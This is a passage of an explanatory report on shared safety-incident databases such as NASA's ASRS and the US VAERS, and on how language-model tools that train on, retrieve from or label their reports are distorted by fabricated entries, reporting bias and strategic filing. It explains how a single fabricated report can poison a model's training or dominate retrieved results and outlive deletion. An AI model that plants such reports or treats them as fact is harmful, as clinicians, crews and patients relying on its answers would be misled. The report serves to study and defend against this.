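# Protecting shared safety-incident databases that AI systems learn from

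## Incident databases and how AI systems learn from them

An incident database is a shared collection of reports about events that caused harm or nearly did. Organisations keep them so that others can learn from what went wrong. Aviation, medicine and computer security have had them for decades, and researchers have more recently started them for AI failures. Each incident report describes one event. A pilot, a nurse, a company or a member of the public may file it, or an editor may take it from a news story or another public source. A typical report has some fields with fixed choices, such as time, equipment and outcome, and a narrative in the reporter's own words.

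Only people used to read incident reports. AI systems now train on the reports, search them to answer questions, sort them and count them, so a false or unrepresentative entry can affect a decision before anyone has read that entry.

Incident databases serve purposes that sometimes conflict. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) lists five for hospital systems: public accountability, answers to patients and families, urgent alerts, a general gauge of risk, and learning. The guidance warns that a system run mainly for accountability can make staff afraid to report incidents, which leaves less to learn from.

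### Near misses and the case for pooling

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In WHO's example, a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line, and someone notices before the transfusion starts. If the patient receives the blood but it happens to be compatible, WHO calls it a no-harm incident, and if the patient dies of a reaction, a harmful incident. The mistake is the same in all three cases. Similarly, under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, which SKYbrary's *Reportable Incidents* (2026) reproduces, an accident and a "serious incident" differ only in the result.

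Definitions of "near miss" vary. WHO limits the term to events that never reached the patient. In *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nurses a wider definition that would also include the compatible transfusion. Two hospitals with identical events could therefore record different near-miss totals.

*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* sets out two premises behind the interest in near misses: many near misses usually precede a serious event and share its causes, and the people who were present know details that nobody will remember later. If both are true, a hospital can find a hazard before it kills anyone.

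Even so, a single operator has too few accidents of its own to learn from. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026) puts the commercial accident rate at one per 760,000 flights in 2025, compared with one per 268,703 in 2005. At the 2025 rate, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would expect an accident about every seven and a half years. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how organisations cope with such scarcity by examining rare events in greater depth or by simulating events that did not occur. A shared database also lets them learn from other organisations' events. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew and an investigator learn exactly why a part worked loose, while far away a busy crew misses the signs of the same part loosening on a similar aircraft.

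Large incident databases can also show clusters of rare events that no single locality would recognise. US regulators have been moving towards larger ones. According to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a single system in March 2026 to replace its separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices and other products.

### A hypothetical infusion-pump database

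Suppose a group of hospitals keeps a database of 10,000 reports about infusion pumps, the bedside devices that deliver a drug into a vein at a set rate. Only staff can file reports, and outsiders cannot read them. When a pump sounds an alarm, a nurse can ask a language-model assistant, which uses the database to answer.

A collection of that size would need several hospitals. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) studies a Swedish region with about 550 beds, where staff file some 13,000 incident reports a year. Medication errors make up 5 to 6 per cent of them. Even if pump reports arrived as fast as all medication error reports together, the region would need more than twelve years to collect 10,000 pump reports.

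Suppose one of the 10,000 reports is fabricated. It describes a nurse who silenced a particular alarm on a particular pump without consequence, and the alarm turned out to be false. How this report reaches the AI system determines what effect it can have and for how long.

### Four routes into an AI system

**Training text.** Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For a language model, software hides or cuts off part of a text, compares the model's guess with the real words, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next guess closer. Repeating this over a large collection of texts gives the model the collection's vocabulary and patterns. *NASP-T* (2025) describes two such models for aviation. SafeAeroBERT learned from more than 400,000 reports from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which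 investigates US accidents. Aviation-BERT learned from more than 500,000 narratives from the same two sources.

An error that enters this way lasts as long as anyone uses the model, or another model built on it. The pump report has no entry inside the model that an engineer could find and strike out, because training spread its influence over a great many parameters. Deleting the report from the database changes nothing in the model. The sure remedy is to train again without it, which requires a record of what went into the training set. (Whether one report in 10,000 would noticeably alter the answers is a separate matter, which experiments on poisoned training data address.)

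Developers can also put example reports into the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods on a tool that invents plausible aviation hazards for analysts to consider. Adding examples to the prompt improved the validity of the output by about 52 per cent relative to a prompt without examples, whereas simple further training made it worse. The examples were also easier to undo, because an example stops having an effect once someone removes it from the prompt. The tool links each scenario to the most similar real reports, which can help an analyst judge whether the scenario is realistic. However, these reports come from a set held out of the training, so the links cannot identify the training report behind a mistake.

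**Documents retrieved at question time.** Retrieval does not change the model's parameters. When the nurse asks a question, software finds the most relevant reports and gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. The software commonly finds these reports using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces for each report and for the question. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software picks the reports whose lists are closest to the question's.

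A report's share of the database is therefore a poor guide to its influence. The fabricated pump report is one of 10,000 in the database, but if the nurse asks about that alarm and the assistant fetches five reports, it may be one of those five.

Deleting a record works well here if the assistant searches the live database, but many assistants search a copy. For the assistant described in *Building Trust in the Skies*, Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues (2026) downloaded 68,681 NTSB accident records from January 1990 to November 2025. They converted these into a graph of 205,922 entities, such as aircraft and manufacturers, and the relationships between them. If the NTSB corrects a record after the download, the assistant will keep using the old version until someone reloads the data. The design also includes storing answers to repeated queries for a limited time, though the team had not fully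 implemented this. An answer drawn from a deleted record could then survive until the stored copy expired. Iyengar and colleagues caution that retrieved text may be unverified and can carry errors from the source into the answer.

**Items to label or summarise.** The model processes one report at a time and produces a category, a summary or a link to an earlier event. Krifors and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini model to classify whether hospital reports concerned medication errors, and its answers matched those of expert pharmacists on 192 of 200. Agreement fell to 76.5 per cent when the task was to identify the kind of error. Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, used embeddings to match new reports with known events in a database of AI failures, a task that human editors did by hand. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety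 surveillance in radiation oncology*, used four language models to write root causes, lessons and suggested actions for 19 radiotherapy incidents.

A model's output can remain in use after the report behind it is deleted. If a model turns the fabricated pump account into a "lesson learned" and the hospital circulates it, deleting the report does not remove the lesson from staff inboxes. A category in a spreadsheet remains too, unless someone recorded which report it came from and runs the step again. Old labels can also mislead new systems. When the Swedish team first showed their model examples that more than 500 staff had classified over the years, it matched manual classifications only about half the time, which the team attributed to inconsistency in those examples. An organisation can at least keep this use of models separate from training. The FDA, for example, uses a language model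 called Elsa to summarise adverse events, and states that its models do not train on data submitted by the companies it regulates.

A detection algorithm compares the number of reports that name both a certain pump and a certain fault with the expected number. An excess is a signal, which is a reason to investigate but not proof of cause. One fabricated report hardly changes a large count, though it may matter where the expected number is close to zero. Deleting the report corrects the count the next time the algorithm runs, but does not recall an alert that has already gone out.

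Some systems check only whether something has ever happened. One version of the hazard tool that Mascia and colleagues built scores a combination of causes by precedent. Its designers stress that the score measures plausibility, not frequency. For a combination of p causes, the score is the sum, over every size k from 1 to p, of δₖ / C(p, k), where C(p, k) is the number of possible sets of k causes and δₖ is the number of those sets that past reports link at least once to the outcome. Take two causes, icing and a failed flight computer, with an emergency landing as the outcome. If each cause has a precedent but the pair does not, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1. A single report of the pair raises the score to 2, the maximum. Further reports add nothing, so one fabricated report could have as much effect as a thousand.

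### Three kinds of corruption

A fabricated report describes an event that the writer knows did not happen, or did not happen as told. The motive doesn't matter, so a report written as a prank, out of a grudge or as a researcher's test is still fabricated. If a nurse misremembers a dose, the report is mistaken rather than fabricated, although software may not be able to tell the difference.

Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the events that people report and the events that occur. Westbrook, Li and colleagues, in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had reported 1.2 per thousand of these errors, and 13 per thousand of those likely to harm a patient. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors, so an algorithm that ranked the two by reports would have put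 them in the wrong order. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. As'ad notes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that managers cannot tell from a rise in reports whether safety is getting worse or staff are reporting more. Deleting reports would not fix these problems, because they come mostly from reports that nobody wrote.

Strategic filing means filing, timing, wording or withholding reports for the filer's own advantage. The reports themselves may be true. Strategic filing overlaps with reporting bias when people withhold reports. Li and colleagues found that 1,551 of 2,200 operating-room nurses at a Chinese hospital had seen a near miss within a year, but only 30.8 per cent of those who had seen one had formally reported one. The questionnaire's possible reasons for not reporting included lack of time and concern about professional evaluation. Silence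 for either reason adds to reporting bias, but only a nurse who stays silent to protect an evaluation is also filing strategically.

These overlaps are expected because the terms describe different things. Fabrication concerns whether a single account is true, reporting bias concerns the make-up of a whole collection, and strategic filing concerns the filer's conduct.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may file an accurate report only because filing brings immunity from a penalty. The narrative from this strategic filing is as useful to a retrieval assistant as one written out of public spirit. Counts of reports are less reliable, because if immunity covers only some violations, pilots will report those more often, and a tally will make them look more common than they are.

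Suppose a law firm finds two hundred people who were harmed while attached to a certain pump, and helps them all file reports in a public database. Every client sincerely blames the pump. Some may be wrong about the cause, but none has invented an event. The firm, however, has strategically chosen which product to report and when. This creates reporting bias, because the pump will look worse than an equally risky competitor that nobody is suing over. If the firm's form adds symptoms that a client never had, that client's report is fabricated.

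The competitor is the hardest to catch. A manufacturer collects genuine failures of a rival's pump and reports each one accurately, but reports no failures of its own pumps. A checker who verifies each report separately will pass them all, because the distortion comes from which failures the manufacturer chose to report. But if a report omits that a porter dropped the pump minutes before it failed, it counts as fabricated even though each sentence in it is true, because the event did not happen as told.

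### What a human analyst notices

A biomedical engineer who read the fabricated pump report might know that the ward never owned that model. The engineer could also call the ward, or question why three similar accounts arrived in the week after a contract dispute. The assistant has only the text unless someone also gives it the purchasing records, the filing dates and the result of the call. According to WHO, a thousand reports in a database may be a thousand people's opinions, each formed within minutes of the event. WHO asks operators to keep these first accounts distinct from the findings of an investigation, but software that receives both as plain text will lose that distinction.

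The eight disagreements in the Swedish study were more ordinary. The model mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug. In two cases it applied its written rules strictly and disregarded organisational or communication problems that the pharmacists thought relevant. To measure consistency, Krifors and colleagues collected six outputs for each report. They suggest that a hospital using the method could trust a result when at least five of the six agree, and have a person review the rest. This rule can catch ambiguous wording, but it would miss a clearly written fabrication if all six outputs accepted it, which they could.

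Human reading also has limits. WHO mentions one large English hospital with 30,000 reports a year, about 80 a day, and nobody follows up every one by phone. Software can find some patterns more easily than people can. Checking the 10,000 pump reports for copied phrasing would require comparing about 50 million pairs, which software can do with the embeddings it already uses for retrieval.

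## The Aviation Safety Reporting System: confidential and unverified reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a US database of incidents reported confidentially by pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, helps fund it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Developers of aviation AI tools use it because its narratives are public, detailed and often frank, but the arrangements that encourage frankness also make the reports hard to check.

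### A near miss that other airlines never heard about

On 1 December 1974, the crew of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 descended too early to 1,800 feet while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an anniversary article in the ASRS newsletter CALLBACK, the crew's chart showed the altitude limits poorly, and air traffic terminology had confused them.

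Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. They told United's anonymous internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots. According to CALLBACK, the FAA also learned of the incident, but NASA's briefing describes the information as shared only within the company. Either way, *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* notes that nobody informed the other airlines. If the FAA did know, the pilots already had somewhere to report but lacked someone to pass the report on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, also found that the FAA had not responded to long-standing concerns about what pilots and controllers were each responsible for after an approach clearance.

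The FAA started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, with exceptions such as crimes and gross negligence, but asked them to report to the FAA itself. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had kept the data from them and manipulated or omitted some of it. Pilots were also reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

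The FAA then turned to NASA, which does research and has no power to punish pilots. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system after two changes kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

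Under one of those concessions, NASA continued to remove aircraft makes and models from reports until 1995. This still affects anyone who searches the older records, and an AI system trained on those narratives would often be unable to learn which aircraft a fault concerned.

### From filing to publication

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators each have their own form, on paper or online. Each form has space for a narrative and an identity strip for the reporter's name and contact details. Airlines can also forward reports from their internal programmes. Slides from NASA (2013) listed 176 such programmes at 75 airlines, and NASA was adding more. The number of reports can therefore rise because an airline has connected its system, even if incidents have not become more frequent.

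Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA sends reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with the reporter's name attached. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a wrong altitude on a chart, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix the problem. According to *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (Hooey, 2021), each analyst has worked for at least ten years as flight crew, a controller, a dispatcher or a mechanic. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

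Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record. In 2013, about 20 per cent of reports matched another report. The analysts then choose which reports to analyse fully and publish, and most reports go no further. NASA received 726,686 reports from 2014 to 2021. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023) counts only 70,829 added to the public database over a longer period, from January 2009 to July 2022. Merging explains only part of the difference.

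A report's chance of selection also depends on its subject. In 2021 Hooey listed drones, hazardous materials and Covid among the subjects on which NASA fully processed every report. These subjects probably make up a larger share of the public database than of the reports NASA receives. An AI system that learns from the database is affected by NASA's selection as well as any reporting bias among the people who filed.

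If a report is unclear or incomplete, an analyst may telephone the reporter, which is known as a callback, and add the answers to the record. Eisenbraun cites figures from 1979, when about 16 per cent of reports needed a call and analysts reached about 70 per cent of those reporters. Analysts therefore spoke to the reporter for roughly one in nine reports.

NASA stamps the identity strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. Analysts also delete names, companies and other details that could identify the people involved.

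**Coding and publication.** Analysts label the event with terms from a fixed list, such as "airborne conflict". After a final check of the coding, the record enters the public database and NASA destroys the original report. The check can catch a label that does not fit the narrative, but it cannot show whether the narrative is accurate.

NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it "does not verify or validate reports" and cannot confirm their details. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data. A language model given only a report's narrative gets the pilot's estimate without NASA's warning.

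The FAA mentions one exception, the alert messages, because they let someone outside NASA look into the hazard. In 2023 a report led the FAA to confirm that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern. After another alert, about ramp procedures, Charlotte airport found that a ramp controller had given the crew incorrect instructions. Such checks are rare, since NASA had issued 7,436 alert messages by the end of 2023, or one for every 278 reports received.

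### The immunity rule and what it rewards

ASRS reporters have two kinds of protection. A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using a report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still act on evidence of a violation from another source, such as a controller.

The second protection, a waiver of penalties, covers that situation. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a violation occurred, but it will impose neither a fine nor a certificate suspension if all of these conditions hold:

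- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action under section 44709 of the federal aviation statute that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

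The waiver does not apply to controllers who are covered by a separate programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program.

The original 1976 waiver was broader. If anyone filed in time, usually within five days, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed to abolish what he called "blanket immunity", because the agency believed it obstructed enforcement. Aviation groups objected, and the two sides settled on the narrower rule, under which each person must file to gain protection. This may have improved the data, because a captain and a first officer now both have a reason to describe the same event, although they can agree on a story first.

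The rule gives some people more reason to file than others. The waiver helps a pilot only if the FAA learns of the violation some other way, so the incentive is strongest when a controller or another crew may have noticed. Someone with a violation on record from the past five years cannot use the waiver, which could discourage reports from the people who make mistakes most often. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a page from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), confirms that pilots often file to obtain the waiver.

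According to Hooey's figures, flight crews filed about 78 per cent of reports in 2020 and controllers filed 4.4 per cent. In March 1996, pilots in the airlines and general aviation (most flying outside the airlines and the military) had filed 95 per cent. These are shares of reports, not rates per flight, so they don't show which group reports the smallest fraction of the incidents it sees. The FAA says that motivation to report differs considerably between groups, that some people have never heard of ASRS, and that people may judge an incident too minor to report.

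The waiver encourages people to report unintentional rule-breaking, such as overshooting an assigned altitude. It gives them no reason to report deliberate shortcuts or hazards that involved no rule-breaking. The database has no accident reports because NASA forwards them instead of keeping them.

The waiver's effect on how pilots word their reports is less obvious. To claim the waiver, a pilot has to show when they filed, and the stamped strip proves that. The FAA doesn't receive the identified narrative and may not use it, so a flattering account should bring no legal benefit. A pilot who distrusts this promise may still stress that the mistake was inadvertent. The FAA acknowledges that some people may file to minimise their culpability, but considers this increasingly rare. Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, offers some support for this view in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident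 Data*. The paper reports that more than 70 per cent of the narratives contained human errors, which most reporters freely admitted.

The waiver also gives no one a reason to invent an event, since a pilot who broke no rule has no penalty to avoid. Someone with a different motive could still file a false report, as the FAA's circular invites reports from "any other person" as well as aviation staff. But the waiver is more likely to lead to strategic filing in the form of a report of a real event with a one-sided explanation.

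### The price of confidentiality

The case for confidentiality rests on the premise that people will not describe their own mistakes to someone who can punish them. Events in 1975 and 1976 support this premise. The FAA's programme already offered a waiver, yet Eisenbraun describes it as having operated "without result". Reports began to arrive after NASA took over, but the aviation organisations started recommending the system at the same time, so it is unclear how much trust in NASA contributed.

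ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 2,568 in March 1996, long after the waiver of penalties was narrowed in 1979. More reports might have come under the old rule, but the system survived the change. In Reynard's view, a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a waiver of penalties, but not without a promise that nobody will use the reports against the people who file them.

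Another premise is that protection makes reports more candid as well as more numerous. Reynard argues that mandatory systems may collect more data, but more superficial data, because people distrust how the authorities will use it. The high rate of admitted error fits this argument. But a candid report can still be inaccurate. For example, a pilot can honestly admit to misreading an instrument and be wrong about which one.

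Finally, reporters have to believe that NASA will keep its promise of confidentiality. If NASA kept the identification strips, reporters would have to trust every future employee and the security of every computer, and hope that no court demanded the names. By returning the strips, NASA makes later disclosure almost impossible. The FAA states that nobody has breached ASRS confidentiality under NASA's management.

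Removing the name from a report also removes much of the information that could be used to test it. For example, nobody today can ask the crew in a 2019 report whether they had switched off a warning system. A researcher also cannot easily find the flight in radar or flight-recorder data, because NASA removes the exact date and leaves only the month (Matthews, 2025, *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

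Analysts also cannot tell which reports came from the same person. Ten complaints over two years about the lights on one runway might come from ten pilots or from one. Matching reports by event will not group these complaints, because each describes a different landing. Analysts cannot give less weight to a source whose earlier reports proved wrong, either. A database could link one person's reports through a pseudonym without keeping the name, but ASRS does not publish such a link.

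Defenders of the system can reply that analysts check reports before removing the reporters' identities. An experienced controller or pilot reads the report, can recognise an impossible manoeuvre and can telephone the reporter. Sometimes the analyst can also compare a second account of the same event. These checks make a crude fabrication harder to publish than it would be on an open web form. The selection step also helps, because an analyst has to find a false report interesting before it can reach the public.

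This reply is only a partial answer. NASA describes callbacks as a way to clarify what the reporter wrote, and the clarification comes from that same reporter. According to the 1979 figures, most reporters never received a call. In 2023 NASA received 408 reports per working day, which would mean about 65 calls a day at the old rate. An analyst would also have difficulty noticing a campaign that builds up slowly, because the identification strips from earlier reports are gone. Analysts can, however, judge well whether a single account is clear and physically plausible.

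How much the lack of verification matters depends on how the reports are used. If a report describes a wrong altitude on a chart, the publisher can check the chart, regardless of who filed the report. A count of altitude mistakes can't be checked this way, because it depends on how many people chose to report and which reports NASA selected. Charles Billings, who helped design ASRS, held that its value lay in close study of the narratives, "not in quantitative knowledge one can gain from counting adverse events". The FAA also advises against using the data to determine distributions or trends.

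### AI tools built on aviation reports

Researchers who apply language models to ASRS reports often produce counts from them. The 2023 study *Examining the Potential* gave ChatGPT 10,000 reports that analysts had attributed mainly to human factors. The model summarised the reports and named the human factors involved, such as confusion or distraction. Analysts had recorded 61 per cent of the factors it named, a precision of 0.61. The model was an early one, and some of the disagreement may be due to the analysts. The study cites earlier research in which six trained annotators each labelled 400 reports and disagreed substantially with one another.

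The team also had ChatGPT assess who was accountable for each incident. The main problem with this task is that the narrative comes from someone involved, and a better model would not solve that. Flight crews file far more reports than controllers, so the model will usually get the crew's version of a radio misunderstanding.

Matthews, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studied resilient behaviour by looking for things that pilots and controllers did right. The study used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, which can run on local computers. This matters for airlines because their internal reports have to stay in-house. The model processed 254,126 ASRS narratives from January 1988 to December 2024, one at a time. It was instructed to quote any passage that showed resilient behaviour and to sort the quotations into four categories, with two examples of each.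 It then condensed the quotations into ten themes per category.

| Category | Example of the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Levelling off after a collision warning | 146,517 |
| Learn | Resolving to ask for clarification next time | 101,816 |
| Monitor | Watching the wings for ice | 48,359 |
| Anticipate | Carrying extra fuel because of forecast storms | 244 |

The figure of 244 is hard to interpret. It is more likely that crews leave successful planning out of a report about something that went wrong than that they seldom plan ahead. The model may also have missed examples or put them in other categories. Matthews reports no comparison with human labels that could settle the question. Some themes suggest mislabelling. Those for "Respond" in runway incidents include failure to follow controllers' instructions, which is not resilient behaviour.

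The large total for "Learn" may partly reflect how people write these reports. When Reynard described the system, each reporter received a copy of the newsletter CALLBACK with the returned strip. CALLBACK prints excerpts from reports in a "lessons learned" format, so regular reporters had a model to follow. A sentence such as "next time I will ask" shows that the pilot wrote down a lesson, but not whether the pilot's flying changed.

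A more serious problem is that ASRS reports are selected by outcome. Suppose many crews respond to a failure in the same way, and most land safely while a few crash. The crews that land safely can file with ASRS, but reports of the crashes go to the NTSB. If a model uses only ASRS reports, that response will always be followed by a safe landing in its data, even if another response would have saved more crews. Researchers would have to include accidents to learn which behaviour prevents them. Matthews suggests applying the method to NTSB investigation reports, which would make this comparison possible.

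Matthews also plots how often three of the categories appear over time, for airlines and for general aviation. The FAA warns about this sort of trend. A change in the curve could come from pilots' behaviour, but also from new airline programmes feeding into ASRS or a change in what NASA selects.

The tool by Mascia and colleagues generates plausible hazard scenarios for analysts to consider, using a random sample of 10,000 ASRS reports. After removing reports without a recorded outcome, the team had 9,964 and set aside 1,993 for testing. They ran three small language models in twelve configurations. The one they judged best overall, Llama 3.1 with three example reports in the prompt, still produced invalid output 13 per cent of the time, such as describing a different outcome from the one requested. A second version removed the invalid combinations by using a separate search algorithm to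 choose the combination of causes and the language model only to write the story.

Mascia and colleagues warn that ASRS favours hazards that people noticed and survived, and that catastrophic events are under-represented. Their measure of realism cannot correct for this because it scores each scenario by its similarity to the closest report in the test set, which also comes from ASRS. If pilots rarely report a certain hazard, a good scenario about it will score as unrealistic, and a tool that never produced such scenarios would not score any lower. The team recognises that an unfamiliar event may still be plausible and suggests having experts rate the output. Their tool also leaves out the fields that describe a second aircraft, so it is poorly suited to collisions between aircraft.

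The knowledge-graph assistant by Iyengar and colleagues has different gaps because it uses NTSB accident records instead of ASRS reports. A language model translates the user's question into a query that searches the graph. Professional investigators produced the records, which include the airline names that ASRS removes, so a user can follow one airline through several accidents.

However, a collection of accidents leaves out most near misses. It would contain an event like the TWA crash at Dulles but probably not the United incident that preceded it. Counts from the graph can also mislead, because a manufacturer with many aircraft in service will have more accidents than a small one with the same accident rate. Missing fields are another problem. In one sample answer, the assistant had retrieved two United accidents with no location or manufacturer and replied that it could not produce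 the requested list, which was better than giving a confident ranking based on two incomplete records.

*A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi, 2026) describes an assistant for drone operators and the authorities that assess them. The assistant retrieves only official text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, not incident reports. The team divided the core rules by hand so that each retrieved passage corresponds to one article or piece of guidance, and designed the assistant to answer cautiously when the documents do not support an answer.

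The assistant's collection contains no incident reports, so reporting bias does not affect it and nobody can influence it by filing a false report. For the same reason, it cannot warn of a hazard that the rule-makers overlooked. The hazard at Dulles in 1974 came partly from an official chart, and the United crew discovered it by flying the approach.

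## The US vaccine adverse event database: reports that anyone can file

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a US database of health problems that people had after a vaccination. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, have run it since 1990. Anyone can file a report, including patients, parents and lawyers, and the agencies accept reports without judging whether the vaccine caused the problem. By contrast, NASA's aviation reports come mostly from trained crews, and NASA publishes only a selection of those it receives.

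### From filing to publication

Members of the public can choose whether to report an adverse event, which is any health problem after a vaccination, whatever its cause. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, doctors and other vaccine providers must report certain adverse events, such as a severe allergic reaction within a week of certain vaccines. Manufacturers must report the adverse events they learn of. CDC's *Advisory Guide to the Interpretation of VAERS Data* (2006) also encourages doctors to report every adverse event, even if they think it is a coincidence.

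Many reports describe coincidences. According to the guide, US infants receive over ten million vaccinations a year, usually between the ages of two and six months. High fevers, seizures and sudden infant death are also most common at about that age, so some infants will by chance have one of these soon after a vaccination. A single case rarely shows whether the vaccine was responsible.

Manufacturers must also forward foreign reports of events that are serious and unexpected (not listed on the product's label). Once a manufacturer adds an event to the label, it no longer has to forward foreign reports of that event, so the number of reports may fall even if the vaccine is as risky as before.

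Staff translate each narrative into standard medical terms so users can search for all reports of, say, seizures. A term reflects what the reporter described and may not match a confirmed diagnosis. Staff also ask for medical records when a report concerns a death, a hospital stay or another serious outcome, but not when it concerns something minor like a sore arm. The public files leave out names, but staff keep the reporter's contact details, unlike NASA, which returns them and keeps no copy.

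### Why the reports do not give a rate

VAERS has no count of doses given because nobody files a report when a vaccination goes well. Pharmacies, clinics and state registries keep vaccination records separately. VAERS also has no comparison group of unvaccinated people.

Suppose a million older adults receive a vaccine. A certain heart condition affects 1,200 in every million people of that age each year, vaccinated or not, so about 100 of them will develop it within a month of the dose by chance. The number of reports then depends heavily on how many of these cases somebody reports:

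| Situation (invented figures) | Cases within a month | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless vaccine, little attention | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Vaccine causes 20 extra cases, little attention | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Harmless vaccine, wide publicity | 100 | 40% | 40 |

The real danger adds two reports and the publicity adds thirty, so an AI system with only the reports would probably single out the wrong vaccine.

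Researchers need other data to find out which situation they are in. The CDC investigates concerns from VAERS with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a set of linked health records that covered more than six million people in 2006. Researchers can calculate a rate when they know how many doses people received. History of Vaccines' *Vaccine Injuries Are Real, Rare, and Dwarfed by the Diseases They Prevent* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million doses with 33 confirmed cases of anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a rate of about 1.3 per million.

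### The Incredible Hulk report

Jim Laidler, a US doctor, tested VAERS by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. By his own account, the report entered the database. It was so strange that a VAERS representative contacted him, and after they discussed the system's limitations, the representative asked for permission to delete it, which Laidler gave. He wrote that the report would still be there if he had refused.

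People often tell this story to show that VAERS will accept anything. It also shows that someone read the report and contacted its author. We can't estimate from one old anecdote how many other fabricated reports the database contains, but the anecdote suggests which ones staff are likely to catch. A giant green patient is easier to spot than an invented case of dizziness, which looks like thousands of real ones. An invented death or hospital stay should also be harder to pass off than dizziness, because staff will ask for medical records that don't exist.

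Deleting the Hulk report did not remove it from copies of the database that people had already downloaded. A language model that retrieved the report from one of those copies would probably identify it as a joke. A plausible fabrication would be a bigger problem, particularly if the question was about a rare event with few other reports.

### Reports that came from lawsuits

Lawsuits have distorted VAERS on a larger scale. Goodman and Nordin measured this in *Vaccine adverse event reporting system reporting source* (2006). They downloaded the public files in July 2004 and used a word search to find reports connected with litigation. They reviewed every case involving the symptoms that appeared most often in those reports: overdose, neuropathy (nerve damage), autism, intellectual disability, joint pain and speech disorder.

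In the most recent years of the data, most reports of overdose and neuropathy were related to litigation. So were most reports that concerned thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that many families then blamed for autism. Many reports of autism and intellectual disability were also related to litigation. Nobody had previously disclosed this rise in litigation-related reports.

A word search finds only reports that recognisably mention a lawyer or a lawsuit. It would miss a report that a law firm helped a family to file if the narrative left that out, so the true share may have been higher. The study does not show that the children were healthy or that anyone invented an illness. These reports are better described as strategic filing, because the lawsuits influenced which cases reached the database and when.

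The lawyers selected cases of children who had both received thimerosal and developed autism, because they hoped to prove a link between the two. An AI system that searches the reports for patterns will correctly find that the two go together in the reports, but this would not show whether thimerosal causes autism. More reports of the same kind would make the pattern look stronger.

Training a model only on compensated injuries would not fully solve this problem. The federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a no-fault scheme, has paid roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988 (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). According to History of Vaccines, about 60 per cent of compensation comes through negotiated settlements, in which the government did not conclude that the vaccine had caused the injury. A model trained on these awards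 as confirmed injuries would learn partly which claims the government chose to settle.

### Dangers that open reporting helped to find

The argument for letting anyone file is that nobody knows what a new side effect will look like or who will notice it first. If staff rejected every report that seemed implausible, they might reject the first reports of a real danger, and VAERS has helped to find several such dangers.

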